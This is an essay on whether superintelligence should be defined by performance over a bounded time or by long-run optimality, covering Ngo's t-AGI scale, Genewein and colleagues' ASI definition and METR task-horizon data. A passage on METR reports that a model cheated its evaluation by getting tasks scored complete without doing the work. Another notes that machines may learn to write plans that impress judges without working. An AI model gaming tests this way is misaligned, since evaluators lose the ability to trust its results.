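# Should superintelligence be defined by performance over a limited time or by long-run optimality?

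## Why a definition of superintelligence needs a time limit or a reason to do without one

Superintelligence means, roughly, intellectual ability far beyond that of any human being. Most definitions specify a level of performance and a range of tasks, but not the period over which performance is measured. A machine might beat every human expert at jobs that last a week but do worse than they would at running a hospital for ten years. Another might perform badly for a year while it learns, then outperform everyone permanently. A *bounded-horizon criterion* counts performance only up to a stated finite time, while a *long-run criterion* counts it over an unlimited future, as a total, an average or a limit. The two criteria can rank the same pair of machines in opposite orders.

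### The usual definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of these activities, this machine could design even better ones. But he set no time limit. A machine could fit his description even if it took three hundred years to design a better successor than any human could, although its arrival would change little for anyone alive at the time.

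In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) similarly asked for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with people to making wise decisions and doing original science. He named no time span either, but he implied one when he explained why companies and the scientific community do not qualify. Part of his reason is that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, which is an objection to its speed. Given a month for each answer, the scientific community would do better than any of its members on a great many questions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the bar at large organisations of humans, which raises the same difficulty, because organisations tend to perform poorly over an afternoon but very well over a decade.

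Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, defines a superintelligence as a machine that is either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain. Strongly superhuman means that it beats all humans by a significant margin, and optimal means that nothing could do better. Yudkowsky needs the word "optimal" for games like tic-tac-toe, where even perfect play cannot beat a careful human. Tic-tac-toe ends after at most nine moves, so there is no dispute about what optimal play is. For an open-ended activity such as running a company, "optimal" has no settled meaning until someone decides how to weigh this year's profit against profits twenty years from now.

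The comparison with chess also hides the question of time. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, points out that a spectator can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but can predict that it will win. On this view, a machine that steers the real world would likewise bring about whatever outcome it was steering toward. But a chess game ends, and anyone can then see who won, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares don't say by when the machine would bring about its outcome.

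### Agents, rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, lets us state the problem exactly. An *agent* acts on an *environment*, and the two take turns. The environment sends an observation and a *reward*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the agent is doing, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on the history so far. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses these terms to define intelligence as an agent's expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones.

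Legg and Hutter use a guessing game as one of their illustrations. In each round, the player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and earns a dollar for a correct guess. The player is the agent, the tossing and paying make up the environment, and "always guess one head" is a policy. If the coins are fair, this policy earns a dollar in about half the rounds, and no policy does better. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, a policy of tallying the results and switching to guessing two heads will overtake it, though probably not in the first few rounds.

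Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The standard method is *discounting*, which gives later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 has a present value of about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead. Rewards much further away than the *effective horizon* of 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 20 steps at γ = 0.95, hardly matter.

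The choice of γ can change which agent looks more capable. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that maximizes only reward with one that also values information. On two test problems where it helps to make several observations before committing to a choice, the information-seeking planner had no advantage at γ = 0.9, because the benefit of the observations came too late to matter. At γ = 0.99, its success rate was higher than the reward-only planner's by 7 percentage points on one problem and 22 on the other.

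### Five things called a horizon

Writers on this subject use "horizon" for at least five different quantities, so they can easily argue about one and draw a conclusion about another.

The *evaluation horizon* is the period over which the judge counts an agent's results. If one football club sacks its manager after ten bad matches and another waits three seasons, the clubs are applying different standards, even though their managers may be equally good.

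An agent's *goal horizon* is how far into the future its own goals reach. Somebody who plants an oak for her grandchildren has a goal horizon longer than her life. When an agent chooses its actions by discounted reward, the discount factor γ sets its goal horizon. In the experiment with the information-seeking planner, a lower γ shortened the agents' goal horizon, but the measure used to judge their success stayed the same.

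*Planning depth* is the number of steps ahead that the agent computes before it acts. The owner of a large battery, who buys electricity when it is cheap and sells when it is expensive, needs to forecast prices only for the hours or days ahead, even if the owner intends to stay in business for thirty years. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines an effective planning horizon for this trade as the window beyond which further information about the future adds no profit.

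A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can therefore pursue a distant goal, and engineers build such planners on purpose. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds up the discounted rewards of the next few steps. To account for the steps it does not compute, it then adds a learned estimate of the long-term value of the situation near the end of its look-ahead. In one test environment, looking five steps ahead worked substantially better than looking one step ahead, but looking nine steps ahead brought no lasting improvement over five.

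The best planning depth may also be shorter than the judge's evaluation horizon, so an agent that plans only a short way ahead may still be doing what is best by a long-term standard. *POMRL* (2022) studies agents that plan with a model of their environment learned from limited data. Such a model contains errors, and they affect the plan more the further ahead the agent plans. With few samples, the agent scores best under the judge's discount factor if it plans with a smaller one. As the agent gets more data, the best discount factor for planning moves closer to the judge's. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) cites earlier work that also recommends planning with one discount factor and evaluating with another.

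*Comparison time* is the time given to the humans against whom a machine is measured. A student usually writes a better exam paper in three hours than in one, so a machine that beats the one-hour paper may lose to the three-hour paper. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines efficiency without a time limit. It counts an agent as instrumentally efficient relative to a person if the agent's strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the person can think of. But the entry's examples do mention time. One has a human think about the problem for five minutes. Another is a chess program whose moves an ordinary person should never presume to correct, with an exception for an International Grandmaster who has hours to study the game. Whether the program counts as efficient therefore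 depends on how long the human has to think.

Comparison time and the evaluation horizon are different, though easy to confuse. For example, an engineer may have an afternoon (the comparison time) to sketch a bridge that the city will judge over fifty years (the evaluation horizon).

*Computing time* is the time, or the number of operations, that an agent may use to choose an action or finish a task. For example, a car's navigation system might spend two seconds of computing time on a route that takes eight hours to drive. Legg and Hutter leave computing time out of their definition. They argue that if a rat had human-level learning and problem-solving abilities, nobody would rate it above a human just for having a smaller brain. They do include the speed of learning, because an agent that learns from fewer steps of experience collects more reward.

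Systems often use extra computing time to plan further ahead, but this doesn't always help. *HaM-World* (2026) reports tests of a planner on four control tasks in which only the number of look-ahead steps changed. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long as at the planner's usual 6, and scores were 8.8% to 85.8% lower on three of the four tasks. DreamerV3, one of the systems in the comparison, imagines future steps only during training and acts without looking ahead. These are small systems on narrow tasks, so they don't establish how a superintelligence would work, but they do show that one kind of "horizon" can't substitute for another.

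### Two agents and a crossing point

Legg and Hutter give an example in which the evaluation horizon determines which of two agents scores higher. A steady agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle (their word for a step) and keeps to it. An exploring agent spends its first 80 cycles trying out actions and earns an average of only 0.2 per cycle. After that, it can earn 1.0 in every cycle.

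After n cycles, the steady agent has a total of 0.9n. The exploring agent has 16 from its first 80 cycles and then gains 1 per cycle, so its total is n − 64 from cycle 80 onward. The totals are equal when 0.9n = n − 64, which gives n = 640.

| Cycles counted | Steady agent's total | Exploring agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 | 16 |
| 100 | 90 | 36 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 936 |

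A judge who stops at cycle 100 will prefer the steady agent by a wide margin, while one who stops at cycle 1,000 will prefer the exploring agent, whose lead then grows by 0.1 per cycle for as long as both keep running. The judges disagree only because they stop at different times. Legg and Hutter likewise say that which agent is better depends on how we value near-term reward relative to later reward.

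A judge who uses discounting instead of a cut-off still has to choose a discount factor, γ, and that choice can determine which agent scores higher. If each agent's discounted total is divided by the sum of the discount weights, the steady agent scores 0.9 whatever the value of γ, and the exploring agent scores 0.2 + 0.8γ⁸⁰. The exploring agent therefore scores higher only when γ exceeds about 0.9983, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 600 cycles.

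### The case for a limit and the case against

The argument for a time limit is that persistence can eventually achieve the same result as skill. A bicycle lock with four digits has 10,000 combinations, so a patient child who tries one every five seconds will open it in under fourteen hours. A skilled locksmith may need a few minutes. If all that counts is whether the lock eventually opens, the child and the locksmith do equally well. In their survey of older definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter argue that success in the very long run may not take much intelligence, since trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually produce the desired result. They don't require instant success either, because they consider that a matter of experience. That leaves the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows, which can't be judged without taking time into account.

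Bostrom's later work lends this some support. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of his 2014 book, he distinguishes a mind that does what humans do but faster from one that can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The two differ in what they can do directly, but they can indirectly carry out the same tasks because each could eventually lead to the other. A definition with no time limit would therefore leave out an important difference between kinds of superintelligence.

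But persistence works only where mistakes do little harm and the agent can tell when it has succeeded. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one after another. The questioner hands over each note when the player answers "Yes", but shoots the player for saying "Yes" to the thirteenth. A player who has to learn this by trial and error cannot try again after that mistake.

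The opposing argument is that any cut-off rewards short-sighted agents. Legg and Hutter's simplest illustration is a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for one sixteen times as large as resting in that cycle would give. A one-cycle test would rank an agent that always rests above one that climbs. A longer test fixes this case but not others. If the exploring agent had needed 8,000 cycles to learn its environment instead of 80, it would have caught up with the other agent at cycle 64,000, and a test of 1,000 cycles would again have picked the wrong agent. Legg and Hutter conclude that limited farsightedness is unacceptable in a universal measure, because for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. An agent that knows the cut-off also has little reason to care about what happens after it.

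This argument shows that every cut-off goes wrong in some environment, but not that a generous cut-off goes wrong in the environments people care about. A long-run criterion has an equally awkward flaw, because it ignores delay. By long-run average, an agent that earned 0.2 for its first million years and 1.0 ever after would rank above the steady agent. The criterion is also hard to apply in practice. After 79 cycles, the exploring agent may have exactly the same record as an agent that will earn 0.2 forever, and a judge who has only the record cannot tell which is worth waiting for.

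## Definitions that compare a machine with people given a fixed time

We can judge a machine without observing its whole future by comparing it with people who have a limited amount of time. Ngo (2023), an AI researcher, built a scale on this idea in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Ngo thinks a single yes-or-no threshold for AGI becomes less useful as machines approach it. He defines a *t-AGI* as a system that outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

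### A ladder from one second to one year

Ngo illustrates the scale with six lengths of time.

| Time the experts have | Examples of work at which the system must beat them |
|---|---|
| 1 second | answering trivia questions, recognizing objects in images, knowing what happens when someone pushes a string |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, justifying an opinion |
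| 1 hour | sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | negotiating business deals, developing new apps, reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | founding a startup, writing an operating system, becoming proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | basically everything |

The definition is easier to meet than it may sound, because it uses the word "most" twice. If judges picked 100 tasks and 100 experts for each, a system could qualify despite failing 49 tasks completely and losing to 49 experts on each of the others. Ngo doubts that the exact threshold matters much, but he insists on a comparison with experts, because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or programming has no clear meaning.

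Ngo gives several reasons for ordering tasks by length. He thinks it is very hard to stay coherent over a long task, and that humans still struggle with it even though evolution presumably selected strongly for it. For large language models, the longer a session runs, the less it resembles anything in their training. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and calendar time, so developers can gather less data. In 2023 he rated existing systems as 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. METR, which tests AI systems, has since measured a related quantity, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate.

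Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Ngo's post, contrasted two jobs that each take a person about a month: summarizing a 10,000-page book, and doing original research on a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. He thought machines might soon manage the summary, but that language models would never be able to do the research. Ngo agreed that machines won't master all month-long tasks at the same time, but expected them to do so over a shorter period than people would guess without his scale. He also thought machines would be able to write a passable summary long before they could beat an expert's.

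Byrnes's prediction now looks too pessimistic, at least in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The translation is more like the book summary, since the original program guides every step. The proof is harder to reconcile with his prediction, although it doesn't show that the machine built up a whole set of new concepts, as Byrnes did for his lidar.

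### Everyone alive, for a year

Ngo describes machines beyond the level of one expert by adding a number of people, n, to the definition. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of n humans who work together on a task for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a machine that outperforms all of humanity working together for a year.

One commenter objected that eight billion people can't in practice collaborate on anything for a year. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem in their definition, which also compares a machine with a group. They count the best result that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, whether it comes from the best individual or from a team of the ideal size. If Ngo's eight billion people may also leave a poem to one poet, adding people can never make the group's result worse.

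Nobody can test a machine against everyone on Earth working together for a year, but real teams still provide evidence. Everyone on Earth could do at least as well in a year as any team of a hundred engineers has done in that time. A machine that loses to such teams on most tasks therefore isn't a superintelligence by Ngo's standard, though beating them wouldn't prove that it is one.

### Whether long projects split into parts

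Some projects take people far longer than a year, such as Ngo's example of proving Fermat's last theorem. He argues that a one-year limit is enough anyway, because people can almost always divide such projects into subtasks that don't require knowledge of the whole, though he concedes that such knowledge often helps. If he is right, a machine that beats experts at every year-long part should also beat them at the whole project.

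Human organisations are some evidence for his view. Large companies outlast their employees, and research programmes continue for decades as successive students each finish a piece in a few years. These employees and students can do their part without knowing everything that came before.

But someone has to choose the parts and fit them together, and often nobody can do that at the start. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years before he announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem. A colleague could have taken over one part of that work only after Wiles knew what the parts were.

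A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on knowledge of the whole project. Suppose a project has ten year-long parts and fails if any part fails. A machine gets each part right 95% of the time, and experts who see only their own part get it right 90% of the time. If the parts are independent, the machine has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of completing the project, and the experts have a 0.90¹⁰, or about 35%, chance. The machine's advantage therefore grows from 5 percentage points on each part to about 25 on the whole project.

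Suppose a third group of experts stays together for all ten years. In year seven, they notice that something they did in year three won't work, and they fix it. If this raises their success rate to 97% per part, they complete the project about 74% of the time and beat the machine. The machine might gain just as much from remembering the whole project, but a one-year test against experts who see only one part can't measure that gain.

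Other projects take a long time because they involve waiting. A study that follows newborns until they are thirty splits easily into simple yearly rounds of measurement, but even eight billion people can't finish it in a year.

### Ten years with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues allow more time. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as at least a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Each group is about the size of a specialized research field or a large corporation. The experts have only the technology and culture of 2010, including its education and textbooks. The system must also do the same tasks in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so it gets at most about a year for a problem on which the experts spend ten.

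They offer these figures as an illustration, and their summary gives a looser version with thousands of experts working for years. They don't need an exact threshold, because they picture intelligence as a continuum that ends in AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can fully implement. They want superintelligence to mean a clear step up from AGI, which they place at about the level of the median individual today.

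Genewein and colleagues fix the date because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, which raises the bar for a machine compared with them. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and giving it the task, so no machine could reliably beat them. Genewein and colleagues judge that a group starting with the technology of 2010 could not build a superintelligence within its ten years. Nobody built one in the decade after 2010, which fits their judgement, though the world's AI researchers were not a single team working to a plan.

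Ngo sets no such date, which becomes a problem for his definition as AI improves. Once humanity is within a year of building a superintelligence, eight billion people given a year could build one and use it. To qualify as superintelligent, a machine would then have to outperform people who have a machine as capable as itself. Adding a date would solve this problem.

A fixed date has drawbacks too. Genewein and colleagues restrict the people's technology but not the machine's, so a machine might win partly because it runs on better computers and has newer instruments. The comparison also becomes harder to imagine every year. Judges in 2040, for example, would have to estimate what experts could have done with thirty-year-old equipment on problems that nobody had thought of in 2010.

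Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that does not depend on a date, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. A pocket calculator meets this standard for multiplication, since human help would not improve its answers. A superintelligence would have to meet it for general intelligence.

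They set the idea aside for two reasons. It raises the standard, perhaps by a lot, because people working with an already superintelligent machine might still add to what it can do. It also invites the misunderstanding that people would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, a machine would still need them to direct it towards results that people find useful and worthwhile.

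The misunderstanding comes mostly from the name, and a different name might avoid it. But this definition also requires someone to decide how long the people and the machine work together before the judge compares the results. Helpers who add nothing to a machine's work in a week might add a lot in ten years, by noticing a slow drift away from what they wanted.

### What the two definitions limit

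| | Ngo: (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI | Genewein and colleagues: ASI |
|---|---|---|
| People's time | 1 year | 10 years |
| Number of people | 8 billion | tens of thousands |
| People's technology | no date | 2010 |
| Range of tasks | most cognitive tasks | virtually all tasks |
| Machine's time | no limit | about a tenth of the people's time, or less |
| Time over which results count | not stated | not stated |

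Ngo's group has 8 billion person-years of work, 40,000 times the 200,000 person-years that 20,000 experts have in a decade. Ngo's bar is therefore much higher for work that people can do in parallel, such as reading every document in the world's archives. Genewein and colleagues set the higher bar for a chain of ten experiments that each take a year and depend on the previous result, because their experts have time to finish the chain, while Ngo's eight billion people have time for only one experiment.

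The chain of experiments also shows a problem with the factor of ten. If each experiment takes a year because a plant has to grow, a machine cannot complete ten of them in sequence in one year, however intelligent it is. The required speed makes sense only for tasks in which thinking takes up most of the time.

Ngo deliberately leaves the machine's time open. In a reply to Byrnes, he explained that the point is to compare what AIs can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a limited time. He expects the main obstacle to be getting a machine to do a task at all. Once a machine can do it, he thinks it will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power.

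Taken literally, Ngo's definition would count a machine that needs a century to answer each trivia question as a 1-second AGI. Byrnes thought such cases were irrelevant to language models, because if GPT-4 can't answer a question about string theory in five minutes, it probably can't answer it in a thousand years. That was reasonable in 2023, but developers now routinely improve answers by letting models compute for longer. Genewein and colleagues note that this can extend a model's abilities beyond the limits of its training. The more a system gains from extra time, the more a definition needs a limit on the system's running time. Another commenter suggested limiting the machine's electrical power and running time, as well as the number of people and their hours. Ngo preferred to count the machine's computing operations.

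### The years of learning behind a quick answer

The time t covers work on the task but not the preparation for it. Byrnes pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second because he had spent years building his intuitions. Byrnes had a similar experience in his own lidar research. After a month or two of work, he could immediately list the good and bad effects of using a laser with lower peak power, even if nobody had raised that question before.

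He proposed that the human should start the task knowing only what appears several times on the internet. He also suggested replacing t with how long someone who had read the whole internet would need to train for the task. Ngo disliked this measure because a college graduate needed no training for many things that the AI systems of 2023 couldn't do, such as finishing a long video game or spending a month planning an event.

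Ngo replied that the lidar example depends on what the task is. If it is a month of original research, it counts as a one-month task. If it is to answer the exact questions that one expert has just spent a month studying, he considered the comparison unfair, since GPT-4 could probably answer other questions about lidar that the expert couldn't. To avoid this kind of cherry-picking, Byrnes suggested a test in which Witten invents a question that no AI could answer and then answers it himself. Ngo responded that an AI could equally well invent a question that no human could answer in one second.

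Ngo's reply works only if someone draws up a fair list of tasks, and he doesn't say how. He also doesn't count what experts learned before starting the task. An expert given one year for a task may have had twenty years of education beforehand. Genewein and colleagues don't count this earlier learning either, so neither definition limits the total human effort behind the performance that a machine has to beat.

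Another commenter applied the same point to the top of Ngo's ladder. Learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes more than a year, so a year doesn't cover everything people do. An AI might do every existing job and still be unable to learn a new one for which it had no training data, in which case people would keep an economic role as new professions appeared. Ngo's ladder includes learning only up to proficiency in a new field, which he places at one month.

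Dividing up the learning doesn't help people, because ten students who each learn a tenth of surgery can't do a surgeon's job. It may help machines, because copies of an AI can learn separately and then pool their experience. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies can share their learning directly, by averaging the changes that training makes to each of them. Learning is probably the hardest task for human groups to divide, but not for machines, so a superintelligence's largest advantage might be in learning, which a one-year comparison doesn't test.

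Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, define "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They argue that a checklist of skills would never end, whereas a tester can time how long a machine takes to learn.

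They set no deadline, however, and judging by speed of learning alone can favour a machine that does worse in the long run. In Legg and Hutter's example, the exploring agent took longer than the steady agent to find a good way of acting, but it eventually earned more in every cycle. A judge who only timed the learning would prefer the steady agent. The judge would also have to say how good a machine must become before the timing ends.

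### Whether long tasks include short ones

A machine that beats experts who have a year will also beat the same experts when they have an hour, as long as the tasks stay the same and extra time never makes an expert worse. If S(x) is the machine's score on task x and H(x, t) is an expert's score with time t, the second condition means that H(x, 1 hour) ≤ H(x, 1 year). So if S(x) > H(x, 1 year), then S(x) > H(x, 1 hour).

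But if the tasks stay the same, the shortest time limits make it too easy for a machine to outperform people. No lawyer can write a legal opinion in one second, so a machine could beat all of them with a single sensible paragraph. Ngo avoids this in his examples by listing different tasks for each length of time, but then the proof no longer applies. Success at year-long research doesn't logically guarantee that a machine knows what happens when someone pushes a string. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, which makes such gaps plausible. Computers struggle with things that people find easy, such as moving around, and do well at things that people find hard, such as chess.

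Ngo predicts that the first systems to beat experts given a hundred times t will be far better than any human at tasks that take only t. If t is three days, these are the first systems to beat experts given about ten months. This prediction doesn't follow from his definition, though it may well be right. One commenter asked how to classify a system that performs at the one-second level on some tasks and at the one-day level on others. Another replied that the word "most" in the definition settles the question in principle, but the result depends on which tasks the tester samples.

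The proof also fails if the machine has limited time. A system that needs an hour to think may win every year-long contest but lose every one-minute contest. The simplest way to fix a definition of superintelligence is to require the machine to win at every length of time up to the limit.

### Other recent definitions that mention time

Few other definitions from 2025 and 2026 give the humans a specific amount of time. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes superintelligence as far surpassing human abilities in all domains and outperforming collective human expertise. It sets no time limit, but its minimum example is many AGIs, each more capable than the top human experts, running at 100 times human speed. At that speed, ten years of human thinking would take about 36 days, whereas at ten times human speed it would take a year. The definition also lets a machine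 qualify through the generality or quality of its work.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) treats speed as a separate skill. It compares a machine with the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, using ten components that each count for 10% of the score. One component is the ability to do simple cognitive tasks quickly. A machine that matched the adult on the other nine but scored nothing for speed would get 90%, however slowly it worked.

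*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) applies time limits to the machine. At level 2, a system must keep improving in one domain for at least seven consecutive days. It must also keep at least 80% of its baseline performance for seven days while the software around it changes, with no human repairs. Level 3 requires it to remember a project for at least 30 days. The autonomy score counts uninterrupted actions only up to a cap, so that extremely long runs can't inflate it.

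Chojecki sets no time limit at the top of his scale, where he describes superintelligence as being better than humans at any task. He proves that a level 3 agent will eventually reach it if the agent keeps improving fast enough, but this could take one year or a thousand. His experiments use synthetic data, so they illustrate the scale but don't show that any real system is on a path to superintelligence.

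### Writing a plan and judging it

None of these limits on working time specifies the period over which to judge the results. Suppose a coastal city asks a machine and a team of engineers for a plan to prevent flooding over the next hundred years, and gives each of them a year to write it. The machine's plan is cheaper and works better for sixty years, but then its sea wall fails in a storm that the engineers' wall would have survived. Under the same one-year limit, the machine wins if the city judges the plans after ten or fifty years, but may lose if it judges them after a hundred.

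The difference hardly matters for some tasks, such as checking a proof in a suitable formal language, which a computer can do without waiting for anything else to happen. It matters a good deal in business. Ngo gives founding a startup as an example of a one-month task, but investors may wait years to find out whether the company succeeds. Even then, the outcome may be weak evidence of the founder's ability. As one commenter noted, a company needs the right product in the right market at the right moment, and a machine could do a better job than human entrepreneurs and still fail.

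A judge can avoid the wait by asking experts to rate the plans as soon as they are finished. But the experts may not recognize a plan that is better than anything they could have written, and the machine may learn to write plans that impress experts whether or not they would work. In 2023 Ngo predicted that AI would beat any human at writing plans by the end of 2025, but he said this would be of limited use because the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and try again. A judge can't evaluate that kind of plan until someone carries it out.

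The time limits in these definitions are therefore compatible with either side of the dispute about short and long horizons. A judge could give humanity one year to prepare, as Ngo does, and then either score the results after a decade or count every consequence for as long as the world lasts.

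## What measured task lengths show about short and long performance

METR has been collecting the kind of evidence needed to apply Ngo's t-AGI scale. It times skilled people on tasks of different lengths and checks which ones AI systems can complete. From the results it estimates a system's *task horizon* (METR's term is "time horizon"), the time skilled people need for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% task horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours. The two hours measure how hard the task is, and the system usually finishes several times faster than the people. METR's test is easier to pass than Ngo's because the system only has to complete the task, not do it better than an expert.

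### How METR measures a task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. The study used tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST, two existing collections of research and software problems, and added 66 shorter ones. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.

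An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. In its simplest form, the chance of success at a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/T)^β), where T is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%, or T × 4^(−1/β). If the 50% horizon is two hours, the 80% horizon is one hour when β is 2 and 30 minutes when β is 1.

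At its 50% horizon, a model may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also doesn't count a series of small, separate tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Ngo's argument about splitting projects doesn't cover this kind of work.

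However, METR stops scoring when the task ends. If an agent writes a program that passes its tests today but that nobody can maintain two years later, METR records a success. So when the task horizon is a week, the evaluation covers a week at most.

### The latest values

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated its earlier figures.

| Model | 50% task horizon | Confidence interval |
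|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

On these figures, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the older set of tasks. The choice of tasks explains most of the changes in individual models' horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of the GPT-4 version in the table fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. In March METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%.

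METR has too few long tasks. Its January collection had 31 that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In May, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The horizon is the task length at which a system fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks that the system fails to estimate it. If the system succeeds at nearly every task, METR can tell that its horizon is long but can't measure it precisely.

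OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made this worse by cheating, which means getting a task scored as complete without doing the work as intended. In June, METR (2026) interpreted the same runs in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
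| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is almost six years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse at work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),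 METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Developers can train a model intensively on problems that a computer can mark. This is harder when the result takes a long time to confirm, as it does for a new research direction.

Records from inside AI companies give much shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. The horizons expected from METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four, and Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

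### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model of why success falls with task length. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. An agent must get through both hours of a two-hour task, so its chance of success is the square of its chance on a one-hour task. The only curve with this property at every task length t is 2^(−t/T), where T is again the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life.

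Under the model, an agent whose 50% horizon is T should succeed at 25% of tasks of length 2T and about 0.1% of tasks of length 10T. Its 80% horizon should be 0.32T, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8, and its 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of T.

One check uses METR's original collection of tasks. The o3 and GPT-5 figures below come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. METR published the Claude Opus 4.5 figures.

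| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by 0.32T | 80% horizon reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

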